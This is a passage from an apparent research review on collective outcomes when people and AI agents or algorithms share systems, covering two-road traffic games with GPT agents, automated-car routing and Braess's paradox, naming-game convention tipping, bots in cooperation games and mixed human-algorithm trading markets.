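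People did spread out between the roads. The team recruited 240 participants, who played 40 rounds in twelve all-human rooms of 20 and saw either the travel times or the tip and warning. Under both messages, imbalance averaged 0.09 and travel time averaged about 62 minutes, the same as if all 20 people had chosen by coin toss. But individual choices were far from random. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, and their habits roughly cancelled out. Under the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip less than a tenth of the time, compared with 11 of 120 people.

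### Twenty seats shared by people and agents

The team then ran 24 mixed rooms with another 240 people. GPT agents filled 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 seats in each room, and every room received the tip and warning for 40 rounds. The people knew that some players were AI but not how many. The agents were not told that people were playing.

The table gives averages over eight rooms of each kind. The second column shows the imbalance expected if people and agents had behaved as they did in unmixed groups.

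| Agents in the room | Imbalance without adaptation | Actual imbalance | Players switching road each round | People following the tip | Average time, people (minutes) | Average time, agents (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 47% | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 17% | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 6% | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 |

Rooms with equal numbers of people and agents, ten of each, were about as balanced as all-human rooms. Imbalance rose sharply only in rooms with fifteen agents. The all-agent groups of the same size were worse still, averaging about 96 minutes.

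People kept the roads balanced by taking the road the agents avoided. With ten or fifteen agents, they did this increasingly as the game went on. They did not need to know how many agents they faced. Their average guesses of the agents' share of players were 63%, 67% and 69% when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%.

If all the agents take one road, this adaptation can restore an even split only while agents make up no more than half the players. With fifteen agents on one road, the imbalance is at least 0.25 even if all five people take the other. This threshold is one half only because the game has two equal roads. With three equal roads, it would be one third.

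The registered analysis divided the rooms into eight blocks, each with one room of every composition. In all eight, imbalance rose and the share of players switching fell as the number of agents increased. For every five additional agents, imbalance rose by 0.095 on average and the share switching fell by 21 percentage points. If the blocks are independent, the probability that all eight would go in the predicted direction by chance is 1 in 256 for each measure. But some blocks shared recruitment sessions. When the team grouped those blocks, the p-value rose to 0.06 or 0.25, depending on the grouping, because so few independent units remained.

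The team also warns that each room's mix of people and agents was tied to when the people arrived. Rooms that needed more people filled first, so those with five agents tended to get the earliest arrivals and those with fifteen the latest. The people in rooms with different mixes may therefore have differed in other ways. The team also completed some rooms after seeing earlier results.

Arrival order is unlikely to explain the jump in imbalance at fifteen agents. Given the roads the agents chose, the lowest imbalance any five people could have achieved averaged 0.238, and the observed imbalance was 0.259. Every room with fifteen agents was also less balanced than every room with five or ten. Arrival order is a more serious confound for the small difference between five and ten agents, and for the finding that people followed the tip more often when there were more agents.

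A difference in instructions also weakens the comparison between people and agents. Only the agents were asked to consider how other drivers might react, and some of their avoidance may come from that request.

The imbalance slowed the agents. With fifteen in the room, they averaged 80 minutes of travel while people averaged 44. If such agents chose roads for clients, those clients would have longer trips than people who chose for themselves. The fall in switching could also mislead an observer, since the rooms where players switched roads least had the worst congestion. None of the mixed rooms faced a sudden change in conditions, so the experiment does not test recovery from a shock.

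Mixing can help even when all the players are agents, as long as they err in opposite directions. In groups of 20 agents, the team gave some the tip and warning and the rest plain travel times. The average travel time was 71 minutes when no agents received the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when all did. About 70% of the agents with plain travel times chose the less crowded road, and almost none of the warned agents did, so a warned minority offset the others' overreaction.

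### Fleets that plan together

A company that directs its whole fleet can avoid such accidental crowding, but it may use that ability against other drivers. In *Social impact of CAVs*, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 human drivers choosing between two routes for 200 days, then replaced some of them with a centrally directed fleet.

When a small fleet minimised its own travel time, its cars became faster, human drivers became slower and the whole system became less efficient. A large enough fleet with the same goal made both groups faster, and human drivers gained more than the fleet did. This is probably because crowding the quicker road mostly delays other people when the fleet is small, but mostly delays the fleet's own cars when it is large. Average delay therefore rises at first and then falls as the fleet grows. When large fleets aimed to slow human drivers instead,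 traffic swung between the routes and everyone lost time.

### How extra capacity can add delay

Automated cars can slow a road network even when each one has perfect information and picks the quickest route. Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, assume that these cars follow one another more closely and so take up less of a road's capacity. Drivers then move to the roads that gained the most capacity, which may slow the network as a whole.

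In one example, 6,000 cars travel from A to D through either B or C. The roads from A to B and from C to D are narrow, and each takes 10 minutes per thousand cars. The roads from B to D and from A to C are wide, and each takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute per thousand cars. A short link from B to C lets cars use both narrow roads. It takes 10 minutes, plus 2 minutes per thousand human-driven cars or 1 minute per thousand automated cars.

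With only human drivers, 1,733 cars use the link and every trip takes 90.8 minutes. With full automation the link can carry more, so 2,000 cars use it. The extra cars add to the congestion on both narrow roads, and every trip takes 92 minutes. Closing the link would cut the trip to 83 minutes. This is Braess's paradox, in which extra road capacity slows everyone down.

Mehr and Horowitz report that in a network of this kind, total delay rose 2.8%, from 504.3 to 518.6, when 10% of cars were automated. The travel times above give an increase of at most 0.4% at the same level of automation. In both cases the harm comes from where the capacity is added, and it does not necessarily shrink as adoption grows. In another of their examples, total delay was higher with full automation than with none.

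Automation provably never increases total delay if everyone travels between the same two places and it raises the capacity of every road in the same proportion. Automating a car then has the same effect as removing part of a car from the whole network. This guarantee fails with several origins and destinations, because automating one group's trips can slow everybody else's. Even then, if capacity rises in the same proportion everywhere and travel times increase linearly with traffic, total delay can be at most a third higher than when all drivers are human.

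Mixed traffic may also have more than one equilibrium. In the example above, the automated cars might take the link or leave it to human drivers, and at 10% adoption either pattern can persist. Total delay then depends on which cars use the link as well as on the share of cars that are automated.

### Automated cars that put others first

An automated car could take the route that adds least to everyone's total travel time, rather than the quickest one. The added time is the car's own trip plus the delay it causes others. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) analyses such cars among human drivers who consider only their own time.

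Suppose a direct road takes 20 + 80x minutes when a share x of drivers use it, and a bypass always takes 80 minutes. Selfish drivers fill the direct road until it also takes 80 minutes, which happens at x = 0.75. The average trip is shortest, at 68.75 minutes, when only 37.5% of drivers use the direct road, so altruistic cars take the bypass.

Up to 25% adoption, this doesn't change travel times, because each altruistic car on the bypass frees a human driver to take the direct road. Beyond that, no human drivers are left on the bypass, and traffic on the direct road begins to fall. At 50% adoption, human drivers take 60 minutes and altruistic cars take 80. The average travel time reaches its minimum at 62.5% adoption and stays there. As in the rooms with fifteen agents, the automated side does worse, though here by design.

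Yi and Wei prove that at least one equilibrium exists if travel times vary smoothly with traffic and never fall as traffic increases. There may be more than one, since people and automated cars can swap roads without changing the total traffic on each. But under a standard family of travel-time formulas, every equilibrium has the same total traffic on each road and the same total travel time. With altruistic cars, total travel time therefore doesn't depend on which equilibrium the network reaches, whereas it did with the cars in the previous example.

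Whether altruism helps depends on the network. Adding altruistic cars never increases total travel time if every trip passes through the same sequence of points and drivers choose only between parallel roads at each stage. If all routes take equally long when empty, altruistic cars make no difference, because they rank the routes as selfish drivers do. On other networks, the first few altruistic cars can increase total travel time. They take a long detour to relieve a busy road, but human drivers then change routes in a way that cancels the benefit. In one simulated network, total travel time rose until about 5% of cars were altruistic, which is very early in adoption. This result concerns average delay, not stability.

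Yi and Wei show that a central planner directing all the altruistic cars would reach the same equilibria as altruistic cars that each decide alone, provided each added car on a road increases travel time by at least as much as the one before.

### Google's experiment in ten cities

Google has tested on real roads whether redirecting a few drivers helps the rest. Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the experiment in *The power of collaboration*, and *Nature Cities* published it as *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*. In each of ten large US cities, the researchers selected about 100 regularly congested stretches of road and altered Google Maps to prefer alternatives with similar travel times. For six months, they alternated between days with altered routing and days with normal routing, so they could compare each city with itself.

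The change affected under 2% of the trips that Google observed. On the targeted stretches, speeds rose by about 2% and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. Any slowdown on the roads that received the diverted cars therefore did not cancel out the gain.

Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), which quotes a report by the news site SFGATE, adds that travel times fell by 0.7%. Speeds rose by about 4.6% in places such as Los Angeles, where the researchers targeted highways. Google declined to tell SFGATE whether it had informed city authorities or the drivers it rerouted.

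The gain is consistent with the two-road model, in which trouble begins when too many drivers respond to the same signal. Google rerouted only a few cars, and only where the alternative was about as fast, so it was unlikely to overload the other roads. The published results cover only one small amount of rerouting, so they don't establish the share of rerouted cars at which the benefit would level off or overshoot would begin.

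Switching the treatment on and off every day also gave people little chance to change their travel habits. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author at the University of California, Berkeley, told SFGATE that if rerouting worked too well, more people would start driving and the congestion would return. For that reason, he said, the team "only operated at the margin".

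## Do groups of people and AI agents agree least when the two are balanced?

In the two-road game, players gained by choosing differently from one another. Many groups instead need their members to choose the same thing, as when colleagues need a shared name for something or drivers need to keep to the same side of the road. People in these groups have no reason to offset the AI agents' choices, because they gain nothing by doing the opposite. The danger is that the group splits, with people following one convention and AI agents another.

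### Forty rounds describing one shape

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test outside traffic of whether mixed groups do worst when people and AI agents are evenly balanced. Each group had 24 players, who were either people recruited at Chinese universities or agents running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B model. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired players at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an ambiguous figure made of seven flat pieces. Each player described it in one English sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. People earned more when the score was higher. They knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many.

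The table gives the average similarity between all players' sentences in the last round, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Agents | People | Agreement | Compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 24 | 0.695 | – |
| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.751 | +8.0% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.534 | −23.1% |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.594 | −14.5% |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.725 | +4.3% |

Agreement was lowest with one third agents, although mixed pairs are most common at one half.

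Chen and colleagues attribute the dip to differences in where people and agents started and how readily they changed. Before any contact, the agents' descriptions resembled one another far more than the people's did, since every agent ran on the same model. The agents also changed less during the game, and in the first 20 rounds people adopted their partners' wording more readily than agents did. With three agents, the agents seem to have moved towards the people, though three are too few for a significant result. With eight or twelve, the two groups favoured different descriptions and neither moved far enough towards the other. With eighteen, the people moved towards the agents.

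People were also less willing to adopt a partner's description if they thought the partner was an AI, by 0.46 points on a five-point scale in a questionnaire about nine of their exchanges. But they were more willing to adopt wording close to the group's average, which moves towards the agents' wording as agents make up more of the group. In the group with eighteen agents, people even preferred descriptions they attributed to AI, though that group included only six people.

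The groups with three and eighteen agents agreed about equally well but on different kinds of description, which a measure of agreement alone would miss. The group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen used "triangle" and "square". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much a description likened the figure to something real, the group with three agents scored 0.80 and the group with eighteen scored 0.05. People in the mostly-agent group were also less happy with the final description.

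### Persistent, adaptable and weaker agents

Chen and colleagues ran three more groups with eight agents each, changing only how the agents behaved. When they told the agents to keep their own wording, agreement fell a further 9.6%, to about 0.48, and the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions more than doubled relative to their influence on the words. When they told the agents to imitate their partners, agreement did not change significantly, but the agents had less influence on the ideas.

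Replacing the model with a smaller one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, made a much larger difference. Agreement rose to 0.725, slightly above the all-human group, so the dip disappeared even though the share of agents stayed the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model could not keep its wording consistent from round to round, which left people free to settle on a description among themselves. The agents probably adopted that description too, because with eight agents in 24 seats, 57% of all pairs include at least one agent, and the average could hardly have been so high if the agents had kept describing the figure in their own way.

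The dip therefore occurs only if the agents are consistent enough to hold a position that differs from the people's. Chen and colleagues used one family of models and warn that the shares at which agreement falls and recovers may differ for other families.

### One group for each share

Chen and colleagues recruited 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people for the five conditions, exactly enough for one group of 24 at each stated share of agents. Each figure in the table therefore comes from a single group.

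The significance tests cannot measure how much groups of the same make-up differ from one another, although the results look very strong, with a z-score of −12.3 for the fall at one third. The z-scores imply standard errors of only 0.013 to 0.017, so small that they must reflect variation among the players or pairs inside a group. These are not independent, because the players had spent 40 rounds influencing one another. If a group happens to settle on a popular description early, all 24 members score highly together.

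Whether these results hold depends on how much final scores vary between groups with the same make-up, which nobody has measured for the description game. Suppose a difference is clear if it is at least twice the standard deviation expected for the difference between two single groups. The standard deviation of final scores among groups with the same make-up would then have to be below about 0.057 for the fall at one third to be clear, 0.036 for the fall at one half, and 0.020 for the rise at 12.5%.

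Counting the additional groups, four groups had the larger model in a third or half of the seats, and all four scored below 0.6. The other four scored 0.695 or more. If the make-up of a group had no effect, these four would be the lowest by chance once in 70 times. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the division into two sets of four was based on the results, and the agents in the four low-scoring groups did not all have the same instructions. Still, a real dip somewhere in the middle is fairly likely. Whether the lowest point is at one third or one half remains unclear, since the scores there differ by only 0.06 and only one group was at one half. The additional groups provide no similar evidence for the small rise at 12.5%.

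The recovery at 75% may also have little to do with the players' efforts. Chen and colleagues used a single figure throughout, chosen partly because ten separate descriptions of it by the larger model had an average similarity between 0.65 and 0.70. Agents that never adapted to anyone would therefore agree with one another about as well as the all-human group did after 40 rounds. In the group with eighteen agents, more than half of all pairs consisted of two agents.

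Chen and colleagues did not disturb any of the groups after they had settled, so low agreement here is evidence only about how well the groups performed. The theory of committed minorities links a group's agreement to its ability to withstand a disturbance.

### How a committed minority tips a group

Suppose everyone in a large group uses the word B, except for a share c of members who only ever say A. From time to time, each of the others listens to three random members and adopts the word that most of them use. If x is the share of the whole group saying A, the chance that at least two of the three say A is 3x² − 2x³. The group is in a steady state when

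x = c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³).

One solution is x = 1, where everyone says A. Any other solution must satisfy

(1 − x)(1 + 2x) = 1 / (1 − c).

The left-hand side is at most 9/8, so once c exceeds 1/9 (about 11.1%), the only solution is x = 1, and the whole group switches to A. Below that share, there are two more solutions. The lower one is stable, and A takes over if x rises above the higher one.

| Committed to A | Share saying A once the group settles | Share beyond which A takes over | Chance that two random members agree |
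|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 5% | 6% | 44% | 89% |
| 10% | 17% | 33% | 72% |
| 11% | 22% | 28% | 65% |
| Over 11.1% | 100% | – | 100% |

A group near its tipping point is fragile because these two shares get closer to each other. With 5% committed, another 38% of the group would have to switch to A by chance before the change sustained itself. With 11% committed, about 5% would be enough. Agreement is also lowest near the tipping point, and it returns in full once the group has switched.

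If the committed members are AI agents, this is a clear case of intermediate fragility, but agreement is lowest at 11% adoption rather than at an even balance. Much as in the description game, agreement falls and then recovers as the group adopts the agents' conventions. The agents in that game did adapt somewhat, which may help explain why they needed a larger share of the group before their conventions prevailed.

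The tipping point depends on how people respond to one another. It would be about 16.5% if each flexible member listened to five others instead of three, and 50% if each could see the whole group and joined its majority. If each copied one random member, there would be no tipping point, and even a tiny committed group would eventually win. A tipping point of 50% therefore requires people to follow the overall majority closely and to have no preference between the two words.

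*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar model in which a member can hold A, B or both. A speaker voices one of its opinions to a listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both drop any other; otherwise, the listener adds it. In a very large, fully connected group, the threshold for the committed minority is 9.8% of members. Above it, the time to reach agreement on A grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Below it, the time grows exponentially with size, because agreement requires an unlikely run of chance events. Such a run is much more likely in a small group, so a team of 24 could switch well below the theoretical threshold.

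Not every model has such a threshold. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) describes one in which even a minority with no committed members always has some chance of winning over the majority. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that the shape of the network and members' movement also affect tipping.

### When both sides refuse to move

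Mixed groups agree least when they are balanced if people and AI agents are equally stubborn. If every AI agent is committed to A and every person to B, the chance that two random members agree is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of AI agents. This chance is lowest, at 50%, when p = 0.5.

Most groups also contain members who can be persuaded. *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2011) adds a second committed group to the model with the 9.8% threshold, which makes full agreement impossible. If the two committed groups are equal and each makes up less than 16.2% of the population, the persuadable members still settle mostly on one opinion, depending on where they started. In a large population, chance takes exponentially long to reverse that majority. If the equal groups each exceed 16.2%, the only steady state is an even split.

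*Divide-and-rule policy in the Naming Game* (2023) reports that when both committed groups are large, the leading opinion changes exactly where the groups are equal in size. The change is gradual, so a small shift in numbers near that point does not cause a sudden reversal.

Agreement is therefore lowest at an even split only if both the people and the agents tend to keep their own conventions. The people in the description game did not meet this condition, since they adapted more than the agents did. People would be more likely to meet it where they have strong reasons to keep their convention, such as a professional standard or a political belief.

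### Tipping among language models

Two studies from 2026 measured tipping points in populations of only language-model agents. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had agents meet in random pairs and choose a word at the same time. Each agent gained 100 points for a match, lost 50 for a mismatch, and could see its last three encounters. Committed agents always chose the same word, and nothing identified them to their partners.

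The threshold depended heavily on the two words. In large populations of a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents being committed was enough to replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. For a different pair of words, the thresholds were 21% and 29%. Some changes happened without any committed agents, while others were impossible however many there were. The words carried equal rewards, so these differences came from the model's biases and how they built up over repeated interactions.

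Flint and colleagues cite tipping points of 10% to 40% in earlier theory and 25% in laboratory experiments with people, but the range among language models is much wider. A tipping point close to one half would therefore be a coincidence that depends on the model and the words used.

Measuring only the threshold for a direct change can also overstate how secure a convention is. A committed group can first promote a third word, which unsettles the established one, and then switch to its real target. In one case with a Qwen model, this worked with a committed group of 14% of the population, while a direct change needed 17%. But fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word needed less total commitment than the direct change.

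De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, looked at opinions instead of arbitrary words. They showed each agent the opinions of all the others and asked which of two it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

P = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here m is the lead of the first opinion, from −1 to 1, β is the pull of the majority, and h is the model's own bias. With β = 1.5 and h = 0.1, an agent picks its preferred opinion 57% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 18% of the time when 80% of the others hold the opposite view. A group of such agents can stay on the opinion that its members would not choose by themselves. This bistability requires β above 1 and a small enough bias, below about 0.14 when β = 1.5.

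De Marzo and colleagues then tested what happens when a disturbance ends. In one test, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 ordinary ones and reversed the group's majority opinion, which stayed reversed after they left. On a question where the model had a stronger bias, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present. Testing whether the group recovers comes much closer to measuring stability than a final agreement score does.

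Neither study included people. Flint and colleagues tested mostly small models and left open how these mechanisms work in mixed groups. The results show that agents can tip other agents, but the share needed to tip a human group remains unknown.

### Groups that a few bots helped

Machines can join a group without competing with a human convention. In an early experiment, Shirado and Christakis (2017, *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*) asked online groups of 20 to choose colours so that no two neighbours in a network matched. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, so a group could get stuck with conflicts that no player could reduce alone. In some sessions, three simple bots replaced three of the people, making up 15% of the group.

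When the bots held the best-connected positions and chose at random 10% of the time, the median time to a solution fell from 232 to 103 seconds. Those groups solved 17 of 20 games within the five-minute limit, compared with 20 of 30 for people alone. The random choices helped the group get unstuck. Bots that never chose at random left people stuck for longer, and bots that chose at random 30% of the time unsettled the whole network. None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position made a significant difference.

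This experiment had 20 to 30 sessions per condition, enough to show how much groups vary, which the description game could not. Even without bots, the middle half of the human groups ranged from 144 seconds to the full 300. If groups in the description game varied nearly as much, one group per condition would tell us little. Shirado and Christakis never changed the number of bots, so their result supports a benefit at 15% but doesn't show what happens at higher shares.

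Bots can also increase cooperation by changing who interacts with whom. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public-goods game, in which players choose whether to help others at their own expense. Cooperation usually decays in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners.

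In simulations reported in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026), cooperation was highest when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network. The network had 800 players with four neighbours each. The simulated people play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and tend to copy those who do well. In this game each player gains by defecting, though both would do better if both cooperated. The bots are placed at random in the network. Some reward cooperators, and others are neutral and give nothing to anyone.

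Even neutral bots help, because they separate cooperators from defectors who would exploit them, but too many bots also separate cooperators from one another. By the paper's formulas, with the simulation's settings, cooperation becomes more common than defection once the share of bots reaches about 5% if they are rewarding, or 17% if they are neutral. Cooperation declines at high shares partly because the model assumes that people copy only other people. When nearly the whole population is bots, people have almost nobody to copy, and cooperation drifts back to 50%.

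### When an AI member changes little

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had groups of three people and one bot play ten rounds of a public-goods game. In every round, each player chose how many of 100 tokens to put into a common fund, which the software multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Some groups heard that the fourth player was an AI and others that it was human. The bot always gave everything, always gave nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

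Among 236 participants, the label changed average contributions by only 0.4 tokens, and the data rule out an effect larger than about 4 tokens. The bot's strategy made no significant difference either. People's contributions depended mainly on what they and the rest of the group had given in the previous round.

This is good evidence that the label alone doesn't have to disrupt cooperation, but every group contained a bot, so the experiment doesn't compare mixed groups with all-human ones. Players also saw only the group's total contribution, not the bot's, whereas people in the description game read each partner's sentence and could guess who had written it. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that effects may appear when players can identify the AI's actions, or when AI players make up more than a quarter of the group.

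People may also give machines less weight outside the laboratory. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave awards to Reddit users from an account that either looked human or announced itself as a bot. Across 2,442 users, including a group that received no award, neither account made people more active. Recipients were less likely to reply to the bot. Those told they had won a bot's lottery wrote slightly less over the next 12 hours, although the researchers did not correct that result for their many comparisons.

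In models of committed minorities, a committed member is exactly as persuasive as anyone else. If people are less persuaded by agents they recognise as machines, tipping a human group would take more machines than these models predict. It would take fewer if the machines passed as human.

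## Are markets less stable when only some traders or sellers use algorithms?

A market needs some disagreement, because every trade takes a buyer and a seller. If all traders want to sell at once, the price falls until somebody is willing to buy. The effect of algorithms on stability therefore depends on how they respond to a price that is too high or too low, and on whether they all respond alike.

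Instability also means different things in trading and in pricing. A trading market is unstable if a price that has strayed from the asset's value keeps moving further away. When sellers set their own prices, the main worry is that rivals will settle on a high price. That outcome is stable but bad for buyers, who benefit when it breaks down.

### A price model with two kinds of trader

In 1998 the economists William Brock and Cars Hommes published a model of a market whose traders forecast prices in different ways. A simple case has two types of trader. Both can hold a safe asset, which turns each unit of money into R units one period later, or a share that pays uncertain dividends. The share's fundamental value is the price its dividends alone justify, and y is the market price minus that value.

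A share p of the traders extrapolate, expecting the next deviation to be g times the last one. The rest expect the price to return to its fundamental value, and *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates* (2017) calls traders of this kind fundamentalists. The average forecast is then a deviation of p × g × y. Traders discount it by R, because they could have earned that return safely. In the form of the model given in *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models using Neural Networks* (2019), this leads to

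next deviation = (p × g / R) × y.

Deviations grow when p × g exceeds R. With g = 1.5 and R = 1.01, the threshold is p = 1.01 / 1.5, or about 0.67. If g were below R, the market would be stable even if every trader extrapolated.

The last column of the table shows the typical deviation when small random shocks of the same size hit the market in every period, compared with the typical deviation in a market of fundamentalists only.

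| Share of traders who extrapolate | What a deviation of 10 becomes one period later | Typical deviation under constant small shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 7.4 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| 65% | 9.7 | 3.8 |
| 80% | 11.9 | grows without limit |
| 100% | 14.9 | grows without limit |

If the algorithms are the extrapolators, fragility rises steadily with adoption, and the market becomes unstable at 67% adoption. If people extrapolate and the algorithms are fundamentalists, the market is unstable with only human traders and becomes stable once algorithms make up about 33% of traders. In neither case does fragility peak at partial adoption.

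A mixed market can even be more stable than one with only people or only algorithms. Suppose people extrapolate with g = 1.5, while algorithms bet on reversals just as strongly, with g = −1.5. A market of either type alone is unstable, but a mixture is stable when algorithms make up between 16% and 84% of traders, because the two errors offset each other.

As in the traffic models with fixed behaviour, a mixed market is never less stable than the less stable of the two pure populations if forecasts use only the last one or two prices. This can fail if they use three. Suppose one type of trader, alone in the market, would make each deviation of the price from its fundamental value equal to 2.7 times the last deviation, minus 2.43 times the one before, plus 0.729 times the one before that. For the other type, the weights are −2.7, −2.43 and −0.729. Either type alone eventually brings the price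 back to its fundamental value. In equal numbers, their first and third weights cancel, and each deviation becomes −2.43 times the one two periods earlier, so the swings grow. Real traders are unlikely to react this violently, but the example shows that two stable trading rules can make a market unstable when combined.

### When traders change their minds

In the full model, traders switch to whichever type has done better recently. If U is a type's recent success, its share of the market is proportional to exp(βU), where β sets how readily traders switch. When both types have done equally well, the market splits evenly and, with the numbers above, deviations fade. If the extrapolators' U exceeds the other type's by 0.72/β, their share passes 67% and deviations start to grow. The lead needed is 0.72 when β = 1 and only 0.07 when β = 10.

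When people can switch between extrapolating and trading on fundamental value, the share of algorithms no longer determines the share of extrapolators. If algorithms that always extrapolate make up half the market, the market reaches the threshold when 35% of the people also extrapolate. If they make up a fifth of the market, it takes 59% of the people. Once algorithms that always trade on fundamental value make up more than a third of the market, the market stays below the threshold even if all the people extrapolate.

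Adoption figures are little help in judging how stable a market is. *Algorithmic trading in experimental markets with human traders*, by Bao, Nekrasova and colleagues, cites an estimate that algorithms already accounted for more than 70% of US stock trading volume in 2011. That is above the threshold in the example, but the figure combines algorithms that follow trends with others that trade against them.

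### People and algorithms in the same laboratory market

The closest example of a trading market that works worst with a mix of people and software agents is an early experiment at IBM. In *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction* (2001), Das and colleagues had six people trade with six software agents in an auction where anyone could post or accept a price at any time. Each trader had a private value or cost, so the researchers could calculate the equilibrium price, where supply meets demand. Earlier markets of only people or only agents had reliably converged on that price, but in the mixed market much of the trading took place far from it. The agents also earned about 20% more than the people.

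Bao and colleagues report that the agents tended to trade among themselves first, which may have left people to trade later and at different prices. But the experiment tested only an equal mix of people and agents, and its unmixed populations came from earlier experiments. Its result also did not hold generally. Bao and colleagues report that Gjerstad (2007), using the same kind of auction with six buyers and six sellers, found that mixed markets usually captured more than 99.5% of the possible gains from trade. A market can capture most of these gains while its price is unsettled, because a trade at the wrong price still benefits both sides if the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

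Feldman and Friedman (2008) varied the mix of people and robots in a market prone to bubbles and crashes, using one person with 29 robots, five people with 25 robots, and five people with five robots. Inexperienced people tended to destabilise the smallest market, where they made up half the traders, and had little effect in the two larger ones. This is consistent with instability peaking at partial adoption, but equally consistent with it falling steadily as adoption rises, because no market contained only people. Market size also changed with the mix, and one trader's mistake matters more among ten traders than among thirty.

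An experiment by Akiyama and colleagues (2017) is closer to the two-type model. According to Bao and colleagues, it compared markets of six people with markets of one person and five algorithms. The algorithms always traded at fundamental value, and the person knew this. Replacing the other people with algorithms removed part of the mispricing, which suggests that people misprice assets partly because they are unsure what others will do. These algorithms are fundamentalists by design, so adopting them should reduce mispricing.

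Other kinds of algorithm can do harm in small numbers. A "sniper" posts no prices and waits to accept a good offer from another trader. This is profitable only while few traders do it, because if everybody waits, there are no offers to accept. In their survey, Bao and colleagues report that market efficiency changed sharply in Brewer and Ratan's (2019) simulations without people once snipers made up at least 20% of traders. They also describe experiments by Veiga and Vorsatz in which a single algorithm traded with 12 people. The algorithm bought 10 of the 24 shares in the market, raising the price, and then sold them. When the asset's true value was low, this kept the price from settling at that value.

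*Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare* (Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth, 2023) compared two kinds of algorithm, each replacing some of the human traders. Algorithms that posted offers for others to accept increased the total gains from trade, but the increase went to the algorithms, so the remaining human traders were no better off.

### Speed can separate the two kinds of trader

In 2012 a team led by the physicist Neil Johnson suggested that people and robots trade with one another only on time scales slow enough for people to react, and that on faster time scales robots trade only with robots. If so, a mixed market can become robot-only at high speeds even when its membership stays the same. Cartlidge and Cliff (2013), in *Evidencing the "Robot Phase Transition" in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, looked for signs of this change in small laboratory markets of people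 and trading agents.

The researchers varied how long each agent waited between actions, from 0.1 to 10 seconds. According to Bao and colleagues' summary, very fast agents could split the market in two and make it less efficient. The agents' advantage over people was smaller when they waited one second than when they waited five, but large again at 0.1 seconds, so it did not rise steadily with speed.

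The British Government Office for Science, which commissioned a review of these experiments for a project on the future of computer trading, describes the change as abrupt. It happens when the robots pass a threshold speed, so it can occur at any penetration rate. Above that speed, the share of trades between people and robots falls towards zero while p stays the same, much as clustering reduces the number of mixed pairs on a road.

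### Expecting an algorithm is enough to change behaviour

Traders' belief that an algorithm might be present can affect prices. In *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) told some groups of six traders that an algorithm might be present and told others that none was. No algorithm took part in any group. Bubbles were clearly smaller in the groups told that an algorithm might be present, so human traders can become steadier before any algorithms are adopted.

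This effect does not always appear. Bao and colleagues report that Angerer and colleagues (2019) made a similar announcement in a market with two linked assets and found no effect on prices. In a prediction market studied by Grossklags and Schmidt (2006), an algorithm that exploited price differences made mispricing worse when nobody knew about it. When the researchers announced its presence, people bid more cautiously and prices became more accurate. The number of algorithms was the same in both cases, so the difference came from what people knew.

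People may also run algorithms while trading by hand. The University of Melbourne's *Human-robot interaction in financial markets* describes an experiment in which participants could launch, stop and replace robots at any time. Bubbles were as large and frequent as under manual trading. Early on, the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, and prices suddenly crashed and surged, which did not happen when everyone traded by hand. Bao and colleagues put the share of trades involving an algorithm at roughly 67% to 80%. Because participants chose when to use the robots, the experiment cannot separate the effect of that share from that of inexperience.

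### Language models as traders

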